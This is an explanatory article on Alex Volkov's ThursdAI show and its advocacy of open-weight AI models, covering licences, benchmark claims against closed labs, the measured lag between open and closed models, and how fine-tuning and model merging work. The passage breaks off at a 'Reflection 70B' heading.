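# Alex Volkov's coverage and advocacy of open-weight AI models on ThursdAI

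## Alex Volkov, ThursdAI and what open weights are

Alex Volkov is a software developer turned broadcaster who hosts *ThursdAI*, a weekly live show, podcast and newsletter about artificial intelligence. The show began in March 2023 and covers topics from chatbots to brain simulation, but Volkov's favourite subject is AI models that anyone can download and run. These are known as open-weight models, in contrast to the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers. Volkov greets new open-weight models with enthusiasm almost every week because free models put pressure on the closed labs, let outsiders examine and change them, and let people run AI on machines they control.

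### From a Twitter conversation to a weekly show

Volkov had no training in machine learning. In an interview for MLOps Community's *Becoming an AI Evangelist* (2024), he described himself as a self-taught engineer of Ukrainian origin who lived in Israel for most of his adult life before moving to Denver. He spent nearly a decade at Fundbox, a financial technology firm, and left in late 2022, according to AI Engineer's conference biography *Alex Volkov* (2026).

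Image generation drew Volkov in. He was playing with OpenAI's image model, DALL-E, when the company started charging for it. Around the same time, Stability AI released a rival, Stable Diffusion, for free. "That free thing was a model, a weight file, and that's it," he told the interviewer. He then picked up Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI had released for download, and used it to build a bot in a weekend. The bot put translated subtitles on videos posted to Twitter, many of them from the war in Ukraine. He built it before he started ThursdAI, and it became Targum, his one-man startup.

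On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Volkov and a friend named Travis joined somebody else's Twitter Space, a live audio room with an audience. When it closed, they opened their own to keep talking. They came back the next Thursday and the Thursday after that. Volkov remembers the first night as a Thursday too, but it was a Tuesday. Travis eventually left to run a startup, and Volkov carried on.

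In ThursdAI (2024), his notes for the show's first birthday, Volkov described downloadable, open-source language models as "nascent" when GPT-4 launched. The first code for llama.cpp, a program for running Meta's Llama model on ordinary computers, was four days old at the time. Stanford researchers had published Alpaca, an early version of Llama with extra training, the day before the launch.

Listeners who wanted to hear the show in the car persuaded Volkov to start a podcast, which he had resisted because he disliked his own voice. Pod Engine's *ThursdAI* directory listing dates the first podcast episode to 14 July 2023 and counts 181 episodes by 16 October 2026. Video followed in late 2024. The median episode lasts an hour and 38 minutes, according to Play Podcasts.

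The format has changed little. Volkov hosts, and a regular panel argues and jokes with him: Nisten Tahiraj, Yam Peleg, Wolfram Ravenwolf and a commentator who goes by LDJ. Some of them test models themselves. When Alibaba updated its Qwen3 model in July 2025, Ravenwolf had already run it through his own version of a standard knowledge test and Tahiraj had tried it on medical questions. For guests, Volkov clearly prefers the people behind the news. "I just love giving the stage to folks who are the creators" of it, he wrote in *ThursdAI* on 2 May 2024. Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team, Maxime Labonne of Liquid AI and staff of Nous Research, a group whose models Volkov follows closely, have come on to explain their models, in Labonne's case Liquid AI's small ones. People from Google DeepMind appear as well, so guests are not limited to open-weight developers.

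When developers come on the show to discuss their own models, listeners get technical detail within days of a release that they would struggle to find elsewhere, but the setting is a poor one for hard questions. Rephonic's *ThursdAI* reproduces a listener review in which Tahiraj, the co-host, partly disagrees. Tahiraj apologised for "tooting my own horn" and praised the show for including criticism, often from the people who build the models and tools.

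After each show, Volkov publishes written notes that group the week's news under recurring headings. The first is often "Open Source LLMs", which covers downloadable large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. "Big CO LLMs + APIs", which covers products from companies such as OpenAI and Google, usually comes second. The order varies, and the notes for 2 May 2024 begin with test scores. In the MLOps Community interview, Volkov called the show "mostly focused on open source and llms".

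The size of ThursdAI's audience is hard to determine. Volkov reported more than 1,000 live listeners on 2 May 2024. In July 2025 he reported more than 20,000 people at a watch party for the launch of Grok 4, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and more than 30,000 a week later during an OpenAI announcement. Those crowds came at least partly for the announcements, so they are a poor guide to the show's usual audience. In *ThursdAI Turns Two!*, Volkov (2025) cited "hundreds of thousands of downloads" over two years. An undated entry in SideStack's *ThursdAI* lists more than 5,000 free newsletter subscribers, and Rephonic ranked the podcast 179th among technology news shows in the United States in June 2026. The audience is specialist, and a large share of it builds things with AI.

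### Weights, licences and experts

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce text, a computer turns the user's words into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. This gives a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

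A model's weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers adjust them over trillions of tokens of text so that the model predicts the next token better. This is the expensive part. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens using two clusters of 24,000 high-end chips, according to Volkov's notes of 18 April 2024. Running the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. Being able to download the weights matters so much because it gives people the product of the training without their having paid for it.

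A company with a closed model doesn't release the file. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model returns text. The company sets the price and the rules, and can change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Others can then copy it, run it and train it further, within the limits of its licence.

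Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the code, information about the training data, and a licence that doesn't restrict use. Most of the well-known downloadable models fail at least one of these requirements, typically the one about data. Without the training data, people can run and fine-tune a model, but they can't recreate it from scratch.

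Volkov says "open source" for nearly all of it. He knows the difference, and calls Llama 3 an "open weights" model in his notes for its release day, but his standing headline covers models under very different terms. A few issues from the summer of 2025 show the range, as Volkov, in *ThursdAI*, described it:

- Apertus, from Switzerland, came with open data, open training recipes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.
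- Nvidia published most of the training data for its Nemotron Nano 9B V2, but under its own licence, which restricts some uses and which Nvidia can revoke.
- DeepSeek released V3.1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything.
- Cohere's Command-A Reasoning was free for research only, and commercial users had to make a separate deal with the company.

Apertus meets the strict standard for open source, or very nearly does, while Command-A Reasoning falls far short of it. Volkov reported these differences fairly and told readers to check that a licence fits their use. He also treats openness as a matter of degree. In the MLOps Community interview he praised the company Nomic for publishing one model's training set as well as its weights, because others could then take over the training. Still, anyone who reads only his headlines will think that "open source" AI is a single thing.

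Volkov's notes constantly use the terms "base model" and "instruct model". A base model has been through the main training but hasn't yet been taught to follow instructions, so it simply continues text. If given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, to get an instruct model that behaves like an assistant. The instruct model is more useful as a chatbot, but the base model is often a better starting point for making a different kind of model, because it hasn't yet been trained to adopt a particular manner or refuse requests. Meta released both for Llama 3, which Volkov immediately called "great for finetuners", meaning people who train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. OpenAI released no base version of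 gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. Within about a week, Volkov was covering an attempt by outsiders to recover one by training the model out of its assistant habits.

The other term, mixture of experts, describes a model that splits much of its network into parallel blocks, called experts, and uses a small component called a router to send each token to only a few of them. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps produce every token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and 384 experts. For each token, the router picks eight experts, as Limitless' *Kimi K2 is the Open Source Claude-Killer* explains, and the model uses about 32 billion parameters, which developers call the active parameters. The router chooses again for every token at layer after layer of the network, and the division of labour learned in training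 need not match any subject a person would name. The Limitless hosts' description of each expert as good at a particular subject, such as mathematics, is therefore useful but too simple.

The design has a lopsided effect on cost. The arithmetic needed for each token depends on the active parameters, while the memory needed depends on all of them, because any expert may be wanted next. The larger Llama 3 model of April 2024 is dense and has 70 billion parameters. Set beside Kimi K2, with one byte of storage for each parameter, it looks like this:

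| | Llama 3 70B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Memory for the weights | about 70 GB | about 1,000 GB |

Kimi K2 does less than half the arithmetic per token but takes up fourteen times the space. Volkov was right about its speed when he wrote that its 32 billion active parameters made it "actually usable while being absolutely massive". But a thousand gigabytes is far beyond any ordinary computer, which he acknowledged a few lines later by adding "if you have the hardware".

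Developers have since taken the idea further. Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to technical readers quoted by Latent Space. Such sparsity may reduce quality. Volkov's notes of 21 August 2025 mention evidence, discussed on the show, that models with more active parameters handle long chains of actions better than very sparse ones.

### Weights & Biases, CoreWeave and a commercial interest

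Volkov is not an independent commentator. In late 2023 he became an "AI Evangelist" at Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking the training of AI models. Evangelists explain and promote a company's tools to developers. In his thread *Big Career News!*, Volkov promised that ThursdAI would continue with "a stronger backing". A few months later, he said in the MLOps Community interview that the company had hired him because of the podcast and that the show was now part of Weights & Biases.

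Even then, his job gave him a reason to like open weights. Weights & Biases makes money when people train and fine-tune models, and every good free model gives more people something to fine-tune. The incentive was mild because the closed labs train models too. Risk.net's company profile *Weights & Biases* lists OpenAI among the customers, along with Meta and Nvidia.

Volkov's commercial connection to open-weight models became much more direct in 2025. In March, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, announced that it was buying his employer, Weights & Biases. Lifeboat Foundation's *CoreWeave Acquires AI Developer Platform Weights & Biases For Reported $1.7 Billion* (2025) credits the price to The Information. In July the combined company began selling access to open-weight models on CoreWeave's machines, starting with Kimi K2. On 24 July Volkov told readers with some pride that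 he was now "part of the decision of which models we host". From then on he was reviewing products that his employer sold and he had helped select. In the same issue, he praised two new Qwen models, gave the company's prices for them and offered readers free credits.

Volkov is open about all of this. The podcast's description begins "From Weights & Biases". Company news mostly has its own section, "This Week's Buzz", though some also appears in the reviews. Volkov regularly names his employer when he introduces himself, as he did at the start of the 14 May 2026 show, transcribed in ThursdAI (2026). In October 2026 he gave a whole episode to a CoreWeave executive, with the company's name in the title.

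Volkov's enthusiasm for open models can't have come from his job at Weights & Biases, because he became enthusiastic about them through Stable Diffusion in 2022, more than a year before he took the job. Nor has the job stopped him from reporting bad news about models the company sells. When Weights & Biases put gpt-oss on its service in August 2025, he advertised the prices and, in the same issue, reported that testers found the models poor at creative writing and weak in languages other than English. The job more likely affects which releases get the most space and how often "try it" comes with a link to his employer, which is a reason to discount his recommendations of hosted models. The technical facts he reports about them are easy enough to check elsewhere.

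### How far to trust the show notes

Volkov writes fast, and mostly for fun. He finished the Llama 3 issue in a hotel lobby during his company's conference, and the GPT-5 issue in a hookah bar in Eastern Europe after seven hours there. He makes small errors. In the Llama 3 issue he once calls Meta's 8-billion-parameter model "7B". In the GPT-5 issue he misdates the start of ThursdAI to 13 March 2023 and counts 32 months from then to August 2025, instead of about 29.

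Superlatives are a bigger problem than slips. Kimi K2 was described as perhaps the most significant open release "ever", and a great many other models have been treated as the best for a week. In ThursdAI's episode list, the title for 5 September 2024 includes the claim that Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Llama, "beats Claude 3.5". Outside testers then failed to reproduce its scores, and the next week's title describes the panel as "reflecting on Reflection 70B". Volkov had repeated a developer's claim too readily, but to his credit he went back to it in public a week later. He similarly called Llama 3's high place in a public ranking "dubious" because the model had failed some simple logic questions in his own tests.

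The notes seldom set out an argument from premises to conclusion. Readers have to piece together his case for open weights from asides, such as a sentence about price in one issue and a complaint about a closed lab in another, and he has never had to defend all of it at once. The wording also needs some care, because it is not always his own. In August 2025 he tried having GPT-5 draft the newsletter in his style and was appalled by the result, though he found a draft by an older model, o3, "fairly true to tone". A week later he let GPT-5 write the introduction, and told his readers so.

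## Competition with closed labs: Mixtral, Llama 3 and later releases

Volkov's most frequent argument for open weights is that open models are catching up with closed ones, and that this competition lowers prices and weakens the hold of the few firms that own the best models. He therefore sees each release that narrows the gap as good news for everybody, including people who will never download a model.

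Volkov often says outright that open source can catch up with closed labs. In May 2024, after volunteers built OpenDevin, a free coding agent that outscored the commercial product it imitated, he marvelled that open source could "catch up and beat a very well funded AI lab, within 8 weeks". He also constantly points out that open models are cheap, as in his episode title of 13 February 2026, "Open source just pulled up to Opus 4.6 — at 1/20th the price". But he mostly leaves readers to infer that cheap open models lead closed labs to cut their own prices, and that everybody gains.

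### Mixtral and the first win over GPT-4

The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 by posting a torrent link with no explanation. Volkov told his readers that it beat GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Mistral's own figures show something close to a draw, which was still remarkable for a model that anyone could download. Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, GPT-3.5 led by 8.32 to 8.30. Mixtral had a clear lead only in programming.

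In April 2024, Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, rose to sixth place on the LMSys Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It was the first open-weight model to overtake a version of GPT-4 there. Volkov called this "huge", but specified that it had beaten the previous year's versions. When OpenAI released a better GPT-4 Turbo the same week, he called it the best model in the world.

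Voters preferred Command R+ to the original GPT-4, even though it scored much lower on MMLU by the developers' own figures. Cohere's model card gives Command R+ 75.7%, while OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

Mistral released the larger Mixtral 8x22B that week, again as a torrent. Volkov thought it seemed "VERY good", and outsiders fine-tuned it in under 48 hours. Mistral compared it only with other open models and made no claim about how it ranked against closed ones. Volkov described that Tuesday as a contest in one-upmanship, because Mistral and two closed labs, Google and OpenAI, all released models that day.

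### What an Arena ranking measures

A visitor to the Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators collect a great many votes and calculate a rating for each model, choosing the ratings that best predict who won. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

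A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%. Even so, a 20-point gap can span several places in the ranking.

The rating also depends on who votes and what they ask. Many requests are easy enough for any good model, so voters choose based on tone, length or layout. On hard questions, a voter may not know which answer is right.

Joe Spisak of Meta announced Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, on stage at a conference held by Volkov's employer, with Volkov in the front row. Volkov wrote that day that the 70-billion-parameter version was closing in on Claude Haiku and even Sonnet, Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. His claim was more modest than Meta's table, which showed Llama ahead of Sonnet by 82% to 79% on MMLU. Meta left Claude Opus, Anthropic's largest model, out of the table. Opus had scored 86.8%.

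Within a week, Llama 3 70B was fifth on the Arena, then sixth. Among English prompts it was second, and briefly first, which put it above Opus. After running his own logic tests, Volkov called the ranking "dubious". He wrote that the model was "clearly not at the level of Opus/Latest GPT-4" and that the Arena has a bias that comes from its users.

He was right. An LMSys analysis from May, which he linked to, found that Llama 3 did best on open-ended and creative requests and worse on mathematics and coding. Its win rate against the top models fell as the prompts got harder. Its answers were also friendlier than its rivals'.

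Developers' own scores have a different weakness, which Volkov discussed on 2 May: a model may have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Scale AI had checked for this by writing new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 13 percentage points lower on the new questions, and Mistral's was among the model families whose scores dropped consistently.

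### Llama 3.1 and the embarrassment of Llama 4

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and Volkov threw caution aside. The title of ThursdAI's *OpenSource GPT4 intelligence has arrived* goes on to say that the model "beats GPT4o", OpenAI's best at the time. The wins he picked out included following instructions and school mathematics. Meta's table was more even:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
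|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 53.6 |

Volkov warned readers that developers' own evaluations "often don't really represent the quality of the model". He also cited tests by Scale, which keeps them secret so that nobody can train on them. Llama ranked first at following instructions in those tests.

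Later measurements support the first half of his title better than the second. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded an open model's score and the day the open model's weights came out. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, which scores old and new models on a common scale. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, which puts the matching closed score at 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o. So GPT-4 intelligence had arrived in a downloadable file, but at about the level of GPT-4o, not above it.

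Meta did not repeat that success with its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, and Volkov did not praise them in the title of his hundredth episode. Meta had advertised second place on the Arena, but with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. The version it released was later ranked 32nd. AINews (2025) relayed an outside coding test in which Maverick, the larger of the two released models, came 41st out of 192, and Scout, the smaller, came 97th.

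By 1 May the Arena itself was facing criticism, which ThursdAI noted in the title of *Qwen 3, Phi-4, OpenAI glazegate, RIP GPT4, LlamaCon, LMArena in hot water* (2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers from Cohere and several universities, had just reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before launching Llama 4. Ratings depend partly on luck, so a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will make its model look better than it is. Closed labs also tested models privately on the Arena. A year earlier, Volkov had followed the speculation about an anonymous "gpt2-chatbot" that turned out to be GPT-4o.

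### Chinese labs take over

After Llama 4, the open models that worried closed labs came mainly from China. Volkov called Alibaba's Qwen 3 "monumental" in May 2025, and by July he was saying that Chinese companies dominated open models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released that August, was something of an American answer. OpenAI's tests, which mostly covered the model's strengths, put the larger version close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed reasoning models. Volkov's verdict was mixed. He was glad to see OpenAI release weights again, but he passed on testers' complaints about the model's writing and its weakness outside English.

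In July 2024 Volkov wrote that Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI was "no joke", but a year later Zuckerberg announced that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source". 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, describes American work on open models shifting from Meta and Google towards chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from the United States had fewer than 130 billion parameters. China's largest had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still listed Meta's Llama and Muse families among open-weight models in October.

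One of the American exceptions was Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Volkov put it first in his title of 16 July 2026, as "Inkling 975B open weights", followed by "Kimi K3 at 2.8T". Only Inkling got the "open weights" label, which was correct that day because Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3 but had not yet made it available to download. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte file, under a different licence from Kimi K2's, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

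Moonshot made fairly restrained claims about K3. *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* (2026) reports that the company conceded the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 mostly beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind, which dates back to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Moonshot's claim roughly agrees with this outside measurement, which was hardly the case with Llama 4.

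### Keeping up or catching up

Volkov's headlines can be checked against other releases in the same way. The developer yaroslavvb ran a similar calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using a different Artificial Analysis index. The table lists some of Volkov's phrases beside the first closed model to reach each open model's level.

| Open model | Volkov's phrase | Closed model at that level | Lag | Measured by |
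|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | "beats GPT4o" | GPT-4o | 71 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | "beating Claude" | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | "doesn't overwhelm with evals performance" | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | "total victory" | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |

Volkov's excitement is a poor guide to how close open models are to closed ones. He was least enthusiastic about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the smallest gap of the four, and "total victory" in June meant matching a model from March.

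By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka estimated that it was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a figure taken on launch day understates how far behind open models usually are. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. All these figures exclude models that closed labs have built but not released.

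Averages over a longer period are slightly higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Hugging Face published its own estimate on 30 November in Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on it, gives the range as two to five months. Mozilla and Hugging Face both favour open models, but their estimates are close to those of people with less at stake.

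Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend more on the test used than on who makes the estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks, where open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to what users will find on unfamiliar work, which is a reason to doubt smaller estimates of the gap.

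In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a trend line through one popular index and found that open models' lag behind closed ones would reach zero on the date in his title. He didn't believe this prediction. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured the lag at 93 days.

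A steady lag means that open models are improving about as fast as closed ones, which is impressive given how quickly closed models improve, but they aren't catching up. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed labs keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Volkov's coverage makes each open release feel like the moment open models draw level, until the closed labs release something new.

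The gap also varies widely by subject. In a software engineering test that Hugging Face cites, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks. AI Founders' *Open Models Now Match the Frontier on Code* (2026) puts open models one point behind Claude Fable 5 on coding and 50 points behind GPT-6 Astra on science. The science comparison uses a newer closed model, which explains some of the difference but hardly all 50 points. A ThursdAI listener could reasonably conclude that open models have caught up for programming, but not for chemistry.

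### Do open models bring prices down?

Open models are cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the comparison. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of web page design and costs $4.40 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of Fable 5's $50. Mozilla finds the best open model three points behind the closed leader overall, at 60% of the price.

Prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens to finish the same job. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis found an average cost per task of $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, which makes K3 about 10% cheaper than Sol.

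Volkov's argument depends on closed labs charging less because of cheap open models, and something like this has happened in some cases. DeepSeek V2, which Volkov billed as "super cheap" in May 2024, set off a price war in China. Within weeks, Alibaba had cut some prices by up to 97% and Baidu had made two models free. In *Kimi K3*, Krohn credits the model of that name with starting "a pricing skirmish" among the big American labs within a week.

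Prices at the top of the market, though, have not fallen much. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. More than three years and dozens of open releases later, Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. In April 2026 Volkov calculated that GPT-5.5 cost about 20% more to use than the model before it, even after allowing for the fewer tokens it needed. The price of any given level of ability, however, has collapsed. In July 2024 he noted that GPT-4o mini had brought costs down by almost 99% in two years. But GPT-4o mini is a closed model, and OpenAI was competing with Google and Anthropic as well as Meta. Better chips and training methods also make older abilities cheaper to provide. Open weights probably speed up the fall in prices, since any hosting company can undercut the others on a model it didn't pay to train, but nobody has shown how much of the fall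 is due to them.

Open weights have clearly given the few dominant firms more competitors. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes the open side as far more crowded. But use of open models is also concentrated. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of the model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻, and most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic therefore comes largely from a handful of Chinese companies, any of which could become more selective about what it releases, as Meta did. Governments could also interfere. Kimi K3 revived a debate in Washington about open models, and Mozilla reports that by September officials had considered a ban and decided against it.

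## Access and modification: Llama 2, Nous Research and community merges

A company can stop releasing models, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have already copied. Volkov's second argument for open weights depends on this. Anyone who has the weights can modify them without asking the developer and publish the result, which others can then modify. One expensive training run can lead to hundreds of models, many of them for purposes the original developer would never have paid for.

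Volkov usually makes the case by counting derivatives. A week after Llama 3 came out, he reported 600 of them on Hugging Face. Nearly all downloads there go to a tiny share of models, so the count is mostly evidence of how easy modification is. Llama 3's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, is a better example. On launch day Volkov named its 8,000-token window as one of the model's few downsides. Two weeks later he listed a version from the startup Gradient with a million-token window.

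### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, so nobody could legally build a business on it or on fine-tunes of it such as Alpaca. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July and permitted commercial use. Volkov greeted it with "Happy LLaMa day!" and counted two fine-tunes within three days.

Llama 2's licence let most people build on the model without asking Meta, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it came out needed separate permission. This affected a few giants such as Google, but not startups that later grew past the limit. The licence also banned using Llama 2 or its output to improve language models outside the Llama family. This mattered more to people who modify models than the user limit did. Meta dropped the ban a year later with Llama 3.1.

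Volkov warned his readers that Llama 2 was weak at code, and Meta's own figures supported this. The largest version solved 29.9% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval test, against 67% for GPT-4. In late August Meta released Code Llama, a version with extra training on code. Almost immediately Phind, a search startup, fine-tuned Code Llama and reported a score of 67.6%. The comparison is imperfect because problems from a public test like HumanEval can end up in training data, and OpenAI had measured GPT-4 in March. Still, models built on Llama 2 had nearly closed the gap in under six weeks, with the final gains made outside Meta.

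### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning uses the same machinery as the main training, but on far less data:

1. Somebody collects examples of requests with good answers.
2. The model reads a request and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the example answer.
3. The program turns this probability, p, into an error score, −ln(p). A probability of 0.2 scores 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, so lower is better.
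4. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it.
5. It repeats this for every token of every answer, usually going through the whole set a few times.

A million examples of a thousand tokens each come to a billion tokens, 15,000 times less than Meta used to train Llama 3. A popular method called LoRA reduces the work further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million numbers to adjust. LoRA can instead train two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

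In September 2025, Volkov told readers that OpenPipe could train a model to a top score on research tasks in a few hours for $300. He made the claim while announcing that his employer's parent company had bought OpenPipe, but the price is believable for a narrow task.

Fine-tuning is much better at changing how a model behaves than at teaching it a lot of new facts. It also helps less when the developer has already fine-tuned the model well. Volkov thought Meta's own instruct version of Llama 3 was "done very well", and he noticed that Dolphin, an early fine-tune by the independent developer Eric Hartford, improved on it only slightly.

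### Nous Research

Volkov's favourite fine-tuners are Nous Research, who began as a loose group of volunteers and became a company. He interviewed them in a special episode in July 2023, days after Llama 2 came out, about how they prepare data and extend a model's context. In January 2024 he covered their Hermes fine-tune of Mixtral, which Nous reported had beaten Mistral's own instruct version on common tests. This supported the case for letting people modify models, because a small group of outsiders had apparently fine-tuned Mixtral better than Mistral had. But they had relied on a closed lab, OpenAI, whose GPT-4 wrote most of the million or so examples they trained on. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to build competitors.

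Hermes 3, released in August 2024, was more ambitious. In *Nous Hermes 3*, Willison (2024) quotes the group's account of training all three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters, mostly on AI-written answers. The data "aggressively encourages" the model to follow instructions exactly, including those in the system prompt, where a user or developer sets its role and rules. Interconnects' *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"* called Hermes 3 the open community's first credible attempt to match how the leading labs refine their models after initial training.

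With Hermes 4, a year later, Nous was promoting its models' personality. Nous Research described the models as "unencumbered by censorship" and "neutrally aligned", and Volkov praised the Hermes series for "uncensored, valuable and creative models". His guests from Nous told him that they had stopped training when the model began to "lose its model soul". They were tracking entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, and stopped when its reasoning became too predictable. Closed labs are unlikely to choose a stopping point that way, and open weights are valuable because they let other people make such choices. Whether the models have more soul is a matter of taste, but Volkov enjoyed Hermes 4 and called it "just fun to talk to".

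Volkov is too close to Nous to be a good judge of its work. He calls its members "our friends" and had them as guests in July 2023, September 2024 and September 2025. LDJ, one of his regular panelists, created the group's Capybara models. Looking back on the day of OpenAI's 2023 developer conference, Volkov said it was special partly because of an event called "keep AI open source" with Nous and the musician Grimes. On the Hermes 4 show, Nous presented its own poker-programming test, on which two Claude models led and Hermes 4 was the best open model. Volkov made clear that Nous had built the test, but he passed on the ranking without advising caution.

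### Averaging models and stacking them

Merging is even cheaper than fine-tuning because it usually needs no training. The simplest kind takes two fine-tunes of the same base model and averages each pair of matching weights. Here model A counts for 75% and model B for 25%:

| | Model A | Model B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Weight 2 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
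| Weight 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A program does this billions of times and saves the result, which is the same size as either parent model. An ordinary computer can do this for models of modest size.

Averaging works because the two parents started from the same weights and moved only a short way from them, so a given weight still does roughly the same job in both parents and in the average. Two models trained separately from random starting points have no such correspondence, and averaging them produces nonsense. Even when the parents share a starting point, their changes can cancel out, as they do for the second weight in the table. More elaborate methods try to prevent this, for example by ignoring small changes and choosing a single direction for each weight whose changes conflict before averaging.

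Stacking, by contrast, copies whole layers and puts them on top of one another. Maxime Labonne, who later joined Liquid AI, made a 120-billion-parameter model this way in May 2024 from a single 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. He stacked seven overlapping 20-layer blocks from the original's 80 layers, making 140 layers in total, with most appearing twice. Volkov listed the result as a "Chonker Merge". It needs about 75% more memory and computation than the original, although it received no further training. Labonne recommended it for creative writing and warned that it struggled with other tasks.

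The evidence for averaging is much better. In March 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, using an automated search to choose the proportions. The search kept the combinations that scored best, varied them and tested again. On school mathematics problems in Japanese, the three parents scored 10%, 18% and 30%, while the merged model, which combined skills in Japanese and mathematics that no parent had together, scored 52%. Within weeks MergeKit, the free program that most hobbyists use for merging, supported this kind of search, and Volkov reported the addition in his 25 April issue.

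Ordinary community merges deserve more suspicion. Merging takes so little compute that a hobbyist can try dozens of versions on a public leaderboard's questions and publish only the one that happens to score best. Meta's private testing later raised the same problem on the Arena. Merges crowded the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard in early 2024, and the site let users hide them. Nous used merging more sensibly. It combined a Hermes model with Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, then trained the result further. Volkov put this "Hermes Merge" in his title of 16 May 2024.

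### Reflection 70B

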